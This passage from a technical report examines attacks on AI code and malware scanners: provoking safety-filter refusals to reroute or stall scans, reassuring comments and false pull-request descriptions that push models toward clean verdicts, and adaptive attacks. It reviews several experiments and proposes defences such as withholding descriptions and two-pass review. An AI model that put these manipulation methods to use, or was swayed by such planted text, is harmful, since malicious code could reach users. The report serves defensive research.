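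Automatic retries give an attacker some influence over which model does the analysis. Pogorelec reports that when Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with Opus 4.8, an older model. An attacker might therefore provoke a refusal so that a weaker model scans the file. For about an hour after the switch, Anthropic also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, which is another good reason to give each file its own conversation. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, so an operator can at least record which verdicts came from the substitute and check them more carefully.

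### What failing closed costs

If a scanner fails closed, anyone who can make it refuse can delay the code it is scanning. Often that code is only the attacker's own submission. For example, a stranger who puts trigger text in a pull request delays that pull request, which does little harm to the project.

The harm is greater when other people are waiting for the same code. If someone gets trigger text into a popular package, every company that scans the next version may have to hold it, even if that version fixes a serious vulnerability. The same could happen by accident. A library for nuclear physics, or a set of test cases for a chatbot's safety filter, might legitimately contain text that sets off a classifier. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger its "cyber" category. An operator should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to hold a file and look further, not as proof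 that the file is malicious.

An attacker can also submit files in bulk. Suppose a package registry scans 2,000 submissions a week, the scanner returns no verdict on 1% of them, and each unresolved case takes half an hour to settle. Those 20 cases take ten hours. Someone who submits 200 files with trigger text adds another 100 hours with almost no effort. Refused requests also count against the registry's rate limit, the maximum number of requests the provider accepts in a given period, so enough of them could leave legitimate submissions unscanned.

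Failing closed is still the better rule for code that can wait, because a delay usually does less harm than stolen passwords. It works best when unresolved cases go to a lightweight automatic check first and the operator limits how many of them one account can create. Urgent security fixes need a quicker route, or the rule will eventually delay an update that would have protected people.

### Access for malware analysts

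Providers could reduce refusals by recognising legitimate malware analysis, which Anthropic accepts in principle. In an explanation of the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Reverse engineering malware (working out what a malicious program does) is benign, while writing or improving it is prohibited. But both kinds of request may contain the same malicious code, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the filters on its generally available models as conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work".

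Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. Anthropic introduced the present three tiers on 6 October 2026. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic aims to decide applications for it within two days. The higher tiers cover offensive work such as penetration testing. Applicants have to verify their identity and meet security requirements, which become stricter on 15 December 2026.

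The November release added a stronger model to this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is open to everyone, while security organisations can apply for Mythos. Pogorelec adds that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security. Claude Security looks for vulnerabilities, so it is not an obvious substitute for a malware scanner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which may deter firms that want to scan private code.

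Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code and systems, so a security vendor that builds a scanner for customers needs separate approval for each product. Products that let customers prompt the model directly are not yet eligible.

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. BlockPort's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse, which OpenAI offered to vetted defenders. The model could look for malware in compiled programs without their source code.

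Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted security work, even for approved users. The programme adjusts only the cybersecurity filters, while those for biology and other subjects apply in every tier. Attackers who fill a file with text about biological weapons, as in Hades, could therefore still stop a scan by an organisation that Anthropic has fully approved for malware analysis.

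## Controlled experiments with misleading comments

An attacker who wants a false clean verdict needs the model to finish its analysis and reach the wrong conclusion. Incident reports can't show how often comments cause this, so experimenters scan identical code with and without them. Thornton did this in February 2026 with vulnerabilities written for the experiment, and Cloudflare did it in April with real malicious scripts. In both experiments the comments had little effect on most models, and some models detected more when the comments were present. One of the cheaper models in Cloudflare's test was a clear exception.

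### Thornton's 100 vulnerable programs

Thornton wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one vulnerability, and confirmed with rule-based static analysis that the vulnerability was detectable. Each program had several versions that differed only in their comments, including one without comments and others with accurate, neutral and subtly wrong comments. Another had comments meant to suppress detection, for example by inventing an earlier security review or a safeguard elsewhere in the system. For the first 30 programs, Thornton added three more elaborate versions, including one with detailed records of a fictitious review.

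Five commercial models assessed these versions under three prompts. Three open-source models assessed only the bare and suppressive versions, under the basic prompt. That made 9,366 evaluations, one for each combination. A few hundred failed, mostly because Perplexity's service was unstable, which left only 75 complete pairs for Perplexity's model.

These are the results for the suppressive comments under the basic prompt:

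| Model | Detection, bare code | Detection, with comments | Newly missed | Newly caught | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
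| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

No detection rate changed by more than five points, and three models did better with the misleading comments than without them. In total, models missed 48 flaws only when the comments were present and caught 53 only when they were present. The weaker models were no easier to mislead. The three open-source models, at the bottom of the table, missed so many flaws even without the misleading comments that this is a much bigger concern for anyone relying on them than the comments are.

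### McNemar's exact test

DeepSeek Chat caught 89 flaws in bare code and 93 with the comments, but this difference alone does not show that the comments backfired. McNemar's exact test, which produced the last column of the table, checks this using only the programs whose result changed. The other 94 programs had the same result both times, so they cannot show whether the comments helped or hurt.

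Six results changed, with one flaw newly missed and five newly caught. If the comments made no systematic difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Six tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes. One of these has no heads and six have exactly one, so the chance of at most one head is 7 in 64. A split of five to one in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure:

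p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.219

Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in five. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, and none of the results for Thornton's eight models came close to that threshold.

For comparison, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a difference that is statistically significant. A DeepSeek model was given notes about the code it was checking, some true and some falsely reassuring. With the false notes, it missed ten flaws that it had caught with the true ones, and caught one that it had missed. If each of these eleven differences were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be p = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹, or about 0.012.

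A non-significant result does not rule out a real effect. If comments made a model miss five more flaws in every hundred and catch no extra ones, the test would give p = 0.063. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes in one direction and none in the other. Thornton considers five points the smallest change that would matter in practice and says the experiment was large enough to detect it. By this calculation, that claim is too strong, at least for one model at a time. The experiment would very probably have detected a ten-point drop. The totals of 48 and 53 are also evidence against a harmful effect common to all the models, although the 101 cases are not independent, because every model saw the same programs.

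The test also doesn't measure how many results changed. With the three open-source models, the result changed for 22 to 29 percent of programs, roughly equally in both directions. The comments could have caused those changes, or the models might have given different answers if run twice on the same code without comments. Thornton ran each combination once, on the grounds that the leading models' answers barely vary at the settings used. A few repeat runs on code without comments would have shown whether that is also true of the weaker models. The cause matters because if a comment reliably hides one flaw in ten and exposes another one in ten, the average stays the same but an attacker can choose a flaw that the comment hides.

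### Telling the model to distrust comments

Under the basic prompt, the suppressive comments led the commercial models to miss 14 flaws, across 11 programs, that they had caught in the code without comments. Thornton then tried a prompt that warned the models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code, and the number of newly missed flaws fell to four. With a third prompt, which prescribed a method for tracing data through the program, the number was ten.

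This result is encouraging because the warning is easy to add, but the evidence is weaker than the fall from 14 misses to four suggests. The commercial models also newly caught 13 flaws under the basic prompt, so many of the 14 misses may have been random variation. Thornton doesn't report how many flaws the models newly caught under the other two prompts, so readers can't run McNemar's test on those results. A model that disregards all comments may also lose useful information from the accurate ones.

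Among the 14 misses, three models missed the flaw in the same Java program when the suppressive comments were present, while the comments misled no more than one model on any other program. The Java program determines in several steps what a user may do, and a model must combine the steps to find the flaw. Perhaps comments do the most harm when the code itself gives only a weak signal of the flaw. The open-source models' results do not support that idea, however, since those models struggled with far more of the programs and still showed no overall loss.

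### Limits of Thornton's experiment

The programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, so the evidence against a false comment was usually a few lines away from it. If a comment in a real project refers to a check in another file, the model may be unable to verify whether the check exists.

The keyword scoring could also hide some successful attacks, because a model that merely echoes a comment denying a flaw could be scored as having found it. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords applied to both versions of a program. This holds for unusual phrasing, which could occur in either version, but not for echoes, since bare code has no comment to repeat. Thornton checked 74 answers and found one echo among the 14 that came from the elaborate versions, but gives no echo rate for the suppressive comments in the main comparison. Echoes were probably rare there, since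 the prompt specified a list of vulnerabilities and a model that found none should have returned an empty list. But even a few would matter, because the differences were one to five flaws per model.

Thornton tested the elaborate comments on only 30 of the 100 programs. These 30 included no Java and were easier. Models caught 98.0% of their flaws in bare code, against 90.5% for the other 70. Detection with elaborate comments was 2 to 11 points higher than detection without comments across all 100 programs, but Thornton noticed the mismatch, and almost all of the gain disappeared when both figures came from the same 30. With so few programs, a loss would have been statistically significant only if a model had missed at least six more flaws, a fifth of the total. Thornton's conclusion that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones may be right, but 30 easy programs are not enough to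 establish it.

Because all 100 programs were vulnerable, Thornton could not measure false alarms either. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, did so in *The state of AI for security*, testing models on both vulnerable code and safe code designed to look vulnerable. With a direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also in Thornton's table, missed 0.1% of the flaws but flagged 91.3% of the safe code. AWS kept only samples that were difficult for models, so the share of safe code flagged would be lower for ordinary code. Still, a model that reports a flaw almost wherever one might exist will keep reporting it despite a comment that the code is safe, and few programmers would put up with the false alarms.

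Operators therefore tune their scanners to report less. When AWS prompted Opus 4.6 to prove that each flaw was exploitable, false alarms fell to 42.7% and the miss rate rose to 7.0%. A scanner tuned this way might be easier to mislead than the one Thornton tested. Anthropic's review template, for example, has a confidence threshold of 8, so a comment that lowered the model's confidence from 9 to 7 would remove a finding that Thornton would have counted as a detection.

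### Cloudflare's 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare avoided one of these weaknesses by using real code. After finding the script with thousands of lines of reassuring comments, its researchers took 100 scripts that the company's rules had blocked. About half were phishing pages, a third were proxies and tunnels, and the rest abused the service to host files or stream media.

In a first trial, which used short extracts with a single block of comments at the top, the comments usually made models more likely to flag the code. For the main experiment, the researchers used as much of each script as would fit and placed the comments at random throughout the code. They made 23 versions of each script, with between one and 1,000 comments in five languages, and sent 18,400 requests to the models. Cloudflare reports on seven models without naming them, calling the three flagship systems "frontier" and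 the four faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments raised detection in four models, did not change it in one and lowered it in two. The only large drop was in non-frontier model 1, from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than they had without any, and non-frontier model 2's detection rate rose from 65% to 91%. Cloudflare's explanation is that so many repeated assurances are themselves a sign of fraud.

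Cloudflare doesn't publish the paired counts that McNemar's test needs, but for non-frontier model 1 the percentages are enough to rule out chance. If the model returned a valid verdict on all 100 scripts, it missed only ten at first, so it can have newly caught at most ten, in which case it newly missed 33. Even this split, the least favourable possible, gives a p-value of about 0.0006. The same reasoning can't settle the smaller changes. A rise from 65% to 75% would be significant if the model newly caught ten scripts and newly missed none, but not if it newly caught 25 and newly missed 15.

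Other figures in the report may explain why this model was so easy to mislead. Only 67 of the scripts were smaller than 3 MB, so at least 23 of the 90 it flagged must have been larger. Its context window held 376 KB, about an eighth of a 3 MB file, so it flagged many scripts after seeing only a small part of their code. That part may have contained good evidence, or the model may have been flagging nearly everything. Testing a few harmless scripts would have shown which, but Cloudflare included none. If the model was flagging nearly everything, its 90% detection rate did not show skill, and the comments mainly made it less likely to flag scripts in general.

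The language of the comments affected how often some models flagged the scripts. With 1,000 comments, non-frontier model 3 flagged 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. Non-frontier model 2 instead flagged the most scripts when the comments were in English. Most of the differences were a few percentage points, too small to interpret without paired counts.

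### File size

The size of the file mattered far more than the comments. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 KB and very few of those over 3 MB:

| File size | Scripts | No comments | One comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
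| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Many of the large files consisted mostly of legitimate libraries, with a little malicious code among them. Cloudflare suggests that models missed the malicious code because it was outside the context window or, when the whole file fit, because the harmless code around it diluted the model's attention.

The files over 3 MB can't show that dilution happens, because they exceeded the largest context window in the experiment, which held 2.8 MB. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts in all, and truncation could explain the whole collapse. The difference matters to an operator because scanning every chunk of a file separately would overcome truncation, but dilution could persist within a chunk if most of its code was harmless.

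### The supposed bypass zone

Cloudflare claims that comments are best at misleading the models when they make up less than 1% of a file. In that range, which the company calls the bypass zone, the models detected 53.3% of the malicious scripts, compared with 67.3% when there were no comments. If the comments were the cause of that difference, a few reassuring comments would hide about one malicious script in seven.

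The claim does not separate the effect of comments from the effect of file size. Suppose each comment takes up 500 bytes. Twenty comments add 10 KB, which is about 0.3% of a 3 MB file but half of a file that was 10 KB before they were added. Low ratios therefore occur mainly in large files, and the models missed most of the largest files anyway. The 67.3% figure, by contrast, covers scripts of every size. Thornton caught the same kind of mistake when results from 30 easy programs seemed to show that elaborate comments raised detection.

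Cloudflare's size table allows a fairer comparison because each row shows how detection changes with the number of comments for scripts of similar size. Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of about 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. With this weighting, the apparent 14-point loss falls to less than two points with one comment and disappears with 20.

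This calculation is approximate. It uses rounded percentages and counts scripts, whereas Cloudflare counted valid answers, and models may have failed to answer more often for some script sizes than for others. It also covers only comment counts of one and 20, while the 53.3% figure pools several counts. The two tables may also cover different models. The ratio table has 789 valid answers for unmodified scripts, but seven models could give at most 700 answers to 100 scripts, so the table seems to include an eighth model that the report doesn't describe. Still, the weighted figure for no comments is within a point of Cloudflare's 67.3%, which suggests that the approximations make little difference.

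A second calculation shows that a modest excess of large scripts could produce the bypass zone. Without comments, the models detected about 91% of the scripts up to 3 MB and 17.6% of the larger ones, which made up a third of the collection. If the larger scripts made up just over half of the under-1% group, that group's detection rate would be 53.3% even if the comments had no effect.

The same problem affects the results for files with a high share of comments. Cloudflare reports detection of 98% to 99% when comments made up more than a quarter of a file, and concludes that the comments had become a signature of fraud. But most of these files were small, and the models caught nearly all small files even without comments. The table of models, which covers the whole collection, is better evidence that large numbers of comments backfire. The average detection rate in that table rose from 68%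 with no comments to about 75% with 1,000, though malformed answers may account for some of the rise if Cloudflare excluded them from this table too.

Comments may still have some effect in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3% with 20 comments. Non-frontier model 1 could account for much of that drop, since it flagged so many of these files at first. An operator who wants to catch more of these scripts would gain little by monitoring the ratio of comments to code, and much more by making sure the scanner checks the whole file.

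### When false reassurance works

*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models did not resist the misleading comments in these experiments simply because they pay little attention to any comments. The study tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on four vulnerable versions of a program that moves assets between blockchains. The models correctly explained the flaw in 24% of cases without comments and in 60% with the original comments, some of which described the flaw. The test covered only four flaws, but the difference is far too big for models that pay little attention to comments.

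It seems more likely that models compare comments with the code and discount those that the code contradicts. Thornton suggests that they learn this from the many real projects where comments and code disagree. This would also explain why misleading comments are more effective against models that write code than against models that review it, since a model writing code has nothing yet to compare the comment with. In one experiment Thornton cites, misleading comments led code-writing models to produce vulnerable code about 76% of the time.

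Liu and Gao's results complicate this explanation. Their false notes described checks that did not exist and cited specific lines, so a model could refute them by reading the function. The DeepSeek model's detection rate still fell from 75% with true notes to 64% with false ones. Four of seven other models, some of them from mid-2026, lost 13 to 19 points. As with Thornton's comments, nobody revised the notes after seeing a model's answers.

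Thornton's table includes a model with the same name, DeepSeek Chat, and it did slightly better with misleading comments. The two experiments may have used different versions, but there are other likely reasons for the difference in results. Liu and Gao presented their notes as the output of a static-analysis tool, which is more credible than a comment by the programmer whose code is under review. Their functions came from real C and C++ projects, and each note concerned the exact unsafe operation. A comment could also address that operation, so Thornton's result does not guarantee that a precise false claim in a comment would fail to mislead a model.

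The same experiment supports the suspicion that some models resist because they flag almost everything. Qwen-Plus lost only one point to the false notes, but it wrongly flagged 69% of the repaired functions when the notes were true. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far a false note moved the verdict towards its claim, compared with a true note about the same operation. On that measure, false reassurance moved verdicts more than false alarms did. The models often checked an alarm against the code and disputed it, but they disputed reassurance far less often.

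### Fixed and adaptive tests

Thornton's and Cloudflare's experiments were both fixed tests, in which the experimenter writes the comments in advance and never revises them. Their detection rates are therefore averages over the comments those researchers happened to write. An adaptive attacker revises the comments after seeing how the scanner responds, and needs only one version to succeed.

Repetition alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that each attempt has a 3% chance of hiding a particular flaw, a rate that would be hard to distinguish from zero in a fixed test of 100 programs. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeded would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one false claim will probably reject similar ones. This makes repetition less useful, but an attacker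 who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation suggests.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that comments adapted to a detector's responses defeated four research detectors in over 90% of cases, while one simple fixed comment defeated them in only 3% to 17%. A good result in a fixed test therefore doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. It is still useful because many attackers never adapt their text, including those who copied the FRUITSHELL comment word for word into other malware.

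Adaptation doesn't always work, either. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapted comments succeeded in only two of 159 cases against reviewers built on Claude Sonnet 5, and in two of 159 against those built on GPT-5.5. These newer models probably explain part of the gap, since two of the four research detectors used versions of GPT-4o and the other two used small open models. Gong and colleagues' reviewers could also run the code, which gave them evidence that comments couldn't alter.

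An attacker needs feedback to adapt. Reviews posted on public pull requests provide it, as do scanners that anyone can install and run. A company that keeps its scanner's verdicts private reveals less, but an attacker could still test attacks on the same commercial model, and the results might carry over.

### Tests on newer models

The commercial models Thornton tested date from February 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs several times. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of misleading comments on Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models.

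Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. They rewrote vulnerable programs as programmers commonly do, for example by moving repeated code into a separate function, while keeping the behaviour and the flaw. They then gave both versions to agents built on six models, including GPT-6 Sol, and counted a success only if the agent produced an input that triggered the flaw. The average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the rewritten code.

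That is a harder task than giving a verdict on a short program, so the loss isn't directly comparable with Thornton's figures. It does show that merely rearranging code can still make recent models miss a flaw they would otherwise detect. Zhu and colleagues did not use misleading comments, so their results don't show whether false comments would mislead these models.

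## Experiments with misleading descriptions of a code change

A pull request's title, description and commit messages are not in the source files, so a scanner that strips every comment from the code can still pass this text to its model. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that the review tool PR-Agent puts the title, description and branch name into its prompt along with the diff, and that the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit uses the title, description and commit messages.

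Misleading comments had little effect on most of the models that Thornton and Cloudflare tested. Experiments with misleading descriptions have found larger effects, partly because the experimenters defined a detection differently.

### Models told that the code is safe

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) began *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* with a controlled test of false assurances. They drew 250 pairs of files from a public collection of real vulnerabilities. Each pair contained a file with a known flaw and the same file after the fix. Three of the vulnerable files had no usable content, which left 247. The files were much longer than Thornton's programs, with a median of 707 lines, and the median fix changed only five lines.

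In the paper's first version (March 2026), four models judged every file under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was safe. The table covers only the vulnerable files and compares the neutral prompt with the firm assertion of safety. The last two columns count only answers that identified the documented flaw, and the researchers checked by hand whether each answer did.

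| Model | Flagged, neutral | Flagged, "safe" | Correct flaw, neutral | Correct flaw, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |

The paper emphasises the fall in the share of files flagged, which ranges from 16 percentage points for Gemini to more than 93 for GPT-4o-mini. The weaker suggestion of safety cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate to 14.6% but changed Gemini's and DeepSeek's rates by less than two points.

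Many of the lost detections meant little, however, because under the neutral prompt GPT-4o-mini also flagged 96.8% of the repaired files, and Haiku flagged vulnerable and repaired files equally often. Some repaired files may contain other flaws, but a model that can't tell the two groups apart isn't detecting the documented flaws. If only correct identifications count, the loss is 28 points for GPT-4o-mini, about 15 for Haiku and less than four for the other two models.

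The paper marks even those two small losses, each nine flaws out of 247, as highly significant (p < 0.001), which seems to be an error. The test that the paper names gives a p-value of about 0.4, and McNemar's test would give 0.004 even if the assurance had made the model miss nine flaws and find no new ones. The experiment is good evidence that a false assurance misled two of the models, but weak evidence about the others.

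Mitropoulos and colleagues also conclude that the bias is lopsided, because calling a repaired file vulnerable raised false alarms by only 0.8 to 13.6 points. But GPT-4o-mini already flagged 96.8% of those files, so its rate could rise by at most 3.2 points. Shahriar and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving eight models the same code in different contexts. Reassuring and alarming contexts moved detections and false alarms by nearly the same amount. The context seems mainly to change how often a model flags code, whether or not the code is vulnerable.

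The March experiment also put the assurance in the prompt itself, as though the operator had written it. An operator's statement warrants more trust than a stranger's description, so these figures don't measure what an attacker could achieve. All four models were inexpensive and are now old. A revision in October raised the number of models to six.

### Injection flaws and memory errors

The files contained two broad kinds of flaw. In an injection flaw, a program treats a visitor's input as part of a command or a web page, as in the earlier database example. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data. The March version concludes that injection flaws are more susceptible to the bias, because the "true positive rate" changed by 12 to 28 points on average for injection flaws and by 4 to 10 for memory errors.

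Most of those changes were increases, but the rates should have fallen if the bias hides flaws. DeepSeek's rate rose in four of the five groups of files, while its overall true positive rate fell. These results can't both be right, because the groups were almost equal in size. The breakdown probably shows precision, the share of a model's reports that were correct, which rose because the models reported far fewer flaws. It therefore doesn't show which kind of flaw became easier to hide.

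Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. When told the code was safe, all four models failed to flag 34 of the vulnerable files, including 23 of the 99 with memory errors (23%) but only 11 of the 148 with injection flaws (7%). This isn't conclusive either, since memory errors may simply be harder to find. The October version also omits the breakdown by type. Shahriar and colleagues drew a more useful distinction, finding that flaws a model must reason about were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognisable surface pattern.

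### Withholding the text

Mitropoulos and colleagues also gave deployed review assistants pull requests that reversed old security fixes and had misleading descriptions, and the assistants approved many of them. The researchers then tested two defences: withholding the description and instructing the assistant to ignore it.

With GitHub Copilot, the researchers only added an instruction to disregard the title, description and commit messages. Copilot then rejected all 12 changes it had previously failed to reject. They repeated only the failed cases, so Copilot might have caught a few on a second attempt anyway. With Claude Code, they first withheld the description, which recovered 11 of 16 missed detections. Adding the instruction brought the total to 15, although some reviews still referred to the text that Claude Code was supposed to ignore.

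The October version drops the instruction and instead withholds more of the text. It also adds CodeRabbit, and the attacker could revise each description up to ten times. These are the numbers of harmful changes that each tool accepted:

| Text in the pull request | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed fix without misleading text | 1 | 3 |
| Misleading text, nothing withheld | 17 | 15 |
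| Description withheld | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message withheld | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments withheld | 1 | 4 |
| All three withheld | 1 | 3 |

When the researchers withheld the description, commit message and comments, the tools accepted only the changes that they had also accepted without misleading text. Withholding the description alone helped much less, especially for CodeRabbit, which was misled in one case by the remaining comments and in another by the remaining commit message. The researchers did not try withholding comments while keeping the description, so the table can't show how much ordinary comment stripping would help.

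The researchers had the tools review each rejected plain reversal ten more times. Claude Code accepted 4% of the time and CodeRabbit 8%, so chance doesn't explain the recovery.

Instructing a model to ignore a change's description is less reliable than withholding the description. Shahriar and colleagues built an attack from forged commit details and a fabricated scan report. It hid up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that a model had previously found, and instructions to ignore such context did not stop it. Text left out of the prompt can't influence the model. But the attackers in the October test revised their descriptions to fool reviewers that read them. An attacker who knew that a scanner withheld descriptions would manipulate whatever the model still received, such as the names in the code.

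The reviewers in Gong and colleagues' study resisted adapted comments far better than Claude Code did in the March test, perhaps because they could run the code and Claude Code was not allowed to.

### SEVRA-BENCH

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared many descriptions of the same harmful change. They took 150 records of real vulnerabilities and reversed each fix to create a pull request that would restore the vulnerable code. A language model then wrote the titles, descriptions and commit messages in 15 framings, or ways of presenting a change. Some framings also added tests or minor edits. The released benchmark has 1,062 malicious pull requests.

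Eight models reviewed the code changes as agents that could read files and search the repository. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted the misleading descriptions best, followed by GLM-5. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok Code Fast did considerably worse. The prompt was for an ordinary code review and didn't mention security, so a dedicated security scanner might do better with the same models.

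Average approval rates ranged from 18.9% for the least effective framing to 39.2% for the most effective. Individual models varied much more. Grok Code Fast approved 90% of the changes under the framing that misled it most, while DeepSeek V4-Flash approved only 20% under the same framing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 approved fewer than 10% under another framing that misled several weaker models.

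Misleading descriptions worked best when they relied on facts outside the repository, which the agent could not check. Agents more often caught claims that the diff contradicted. Of the code changes that GLM-5 approved under its worst framing, it rejected more than 80% when the same code was presented under other framings, which shows that the text affected its decisions.

The approval rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical set of reversed fixes. To save money, Melo and colleagues first ran Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano on every case and kept only those that at least one of them approved. This removed the easiest cases, and it also makes those two models look especially weak. The benchmark has no neutral description for comparison, so it can be used to compare framings but not to measure how much harm a misleading description does overall.

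A bigger gap is that Melo and colleagues don't report how often agents wrongly decline good code, even though the benchmark includes genuine security fixes intended to measure this. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether an agent is accurate or overly suspicious.

Reversed fixes may also be easier to catch than new vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) points out that the diff of a reversed fix centres on the repaired code, unlike the change that originally introduced the flaw. A reviewer of a reversed fix may see a safety check deleted among a few changed lines, whereas the original programmer may have forgotten the check somewhere in hundreds of new lines. Models may also have seen the public fixes in training. Both problems affect Mitropoulos and colleagues' pull requests too.

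### The cost of withholding descriptions

Suppose a pull request is described as rounding the average waiting time in `visits.py`, but the diff also removes the login check from the page that displays it. The problem may not be clear from the code alone, because some pages are public on purpose. The description shows that the removal is unrelated to the announced change. *PRWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread across several pull requests, treats the stated intent as part of what a reviewer must understand.

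A false description can also expose an attacker, and a scanner that discards the description loses this evidence. In Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-nano often declined changes because the description mentioned tests that the diff didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged a fabricated justification or an apparent attack in about a quarter of its reviews.

Removing descriptions would probably also cause more false alarms for honest programmers. They sometimes remove a check because another part of the program now does the same job, and reviewers use the description to find that part. Mitropoulos and colleagues tested their defence only on harmful changes, so nobody knows how many good changes the assistants would have rejected without descriptions.

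### Judging the code before the description

A scanner can keep the benefit of descriptions by using them only after it has judged the code. In the first pass, the model receives the diff and the relevant existing code, without the title, description, commit messages or newly added comments. An ordinary program saves the model's findings. In the second pass, a new request adds the description, and the model checks each of the description's claims against the code and lists anything the code does that the description leaves out.

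In the `visits.py` example, the first pass might report the missing login check with low confidence, or not at all. The second pass would find that a change supposedly about rounding also affects who can see the page, which is a good reason to hold the change back.

The design needs a rule for when the passes disagree. The second pass can safely add findings, but it should dismiss an earlier one only if it can point to code that makes the change safe. If the description alone could cancel a finding, an attacker would only have to mislead the second pass. The operator could send unresolved disagreements to a person, though the same description may mislead that person too.

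Mitropoulos and colleagues' October experiment supports the first pass of this design, but only on a small set of reversed fixes. Melo and colleagues recommend the main step of the second pass, extracting the description's claims and then verifying them, but did not test it.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRGuard, the closest working system, which is built to treat everything a pull request's author writes as an unverified claim. PRGuard first proposes a specific vulnerability and then looks for evidence of it in the repository. On 31 malicious pull requests, it blocked about as many as CodeRabbit did but identified the vulnerability 1.38 times as often. When the flaw was a missing check, it identified three times as many as CodeRabbit. This supports checking claims against code, but PRGuard separates finding a flaw from proving it and does not separate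 the code from its description.

No published experiment appears to have tested the two passes together. A good test would scan both harmful and legitimate changes, each with an accurate description, with a misleading one and with none. It would measure how many attacks the first pass catches, how many more the comparison catches, and how many legitimate changes the scanner holds back by mistake.

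## Parsing code before the model reads it

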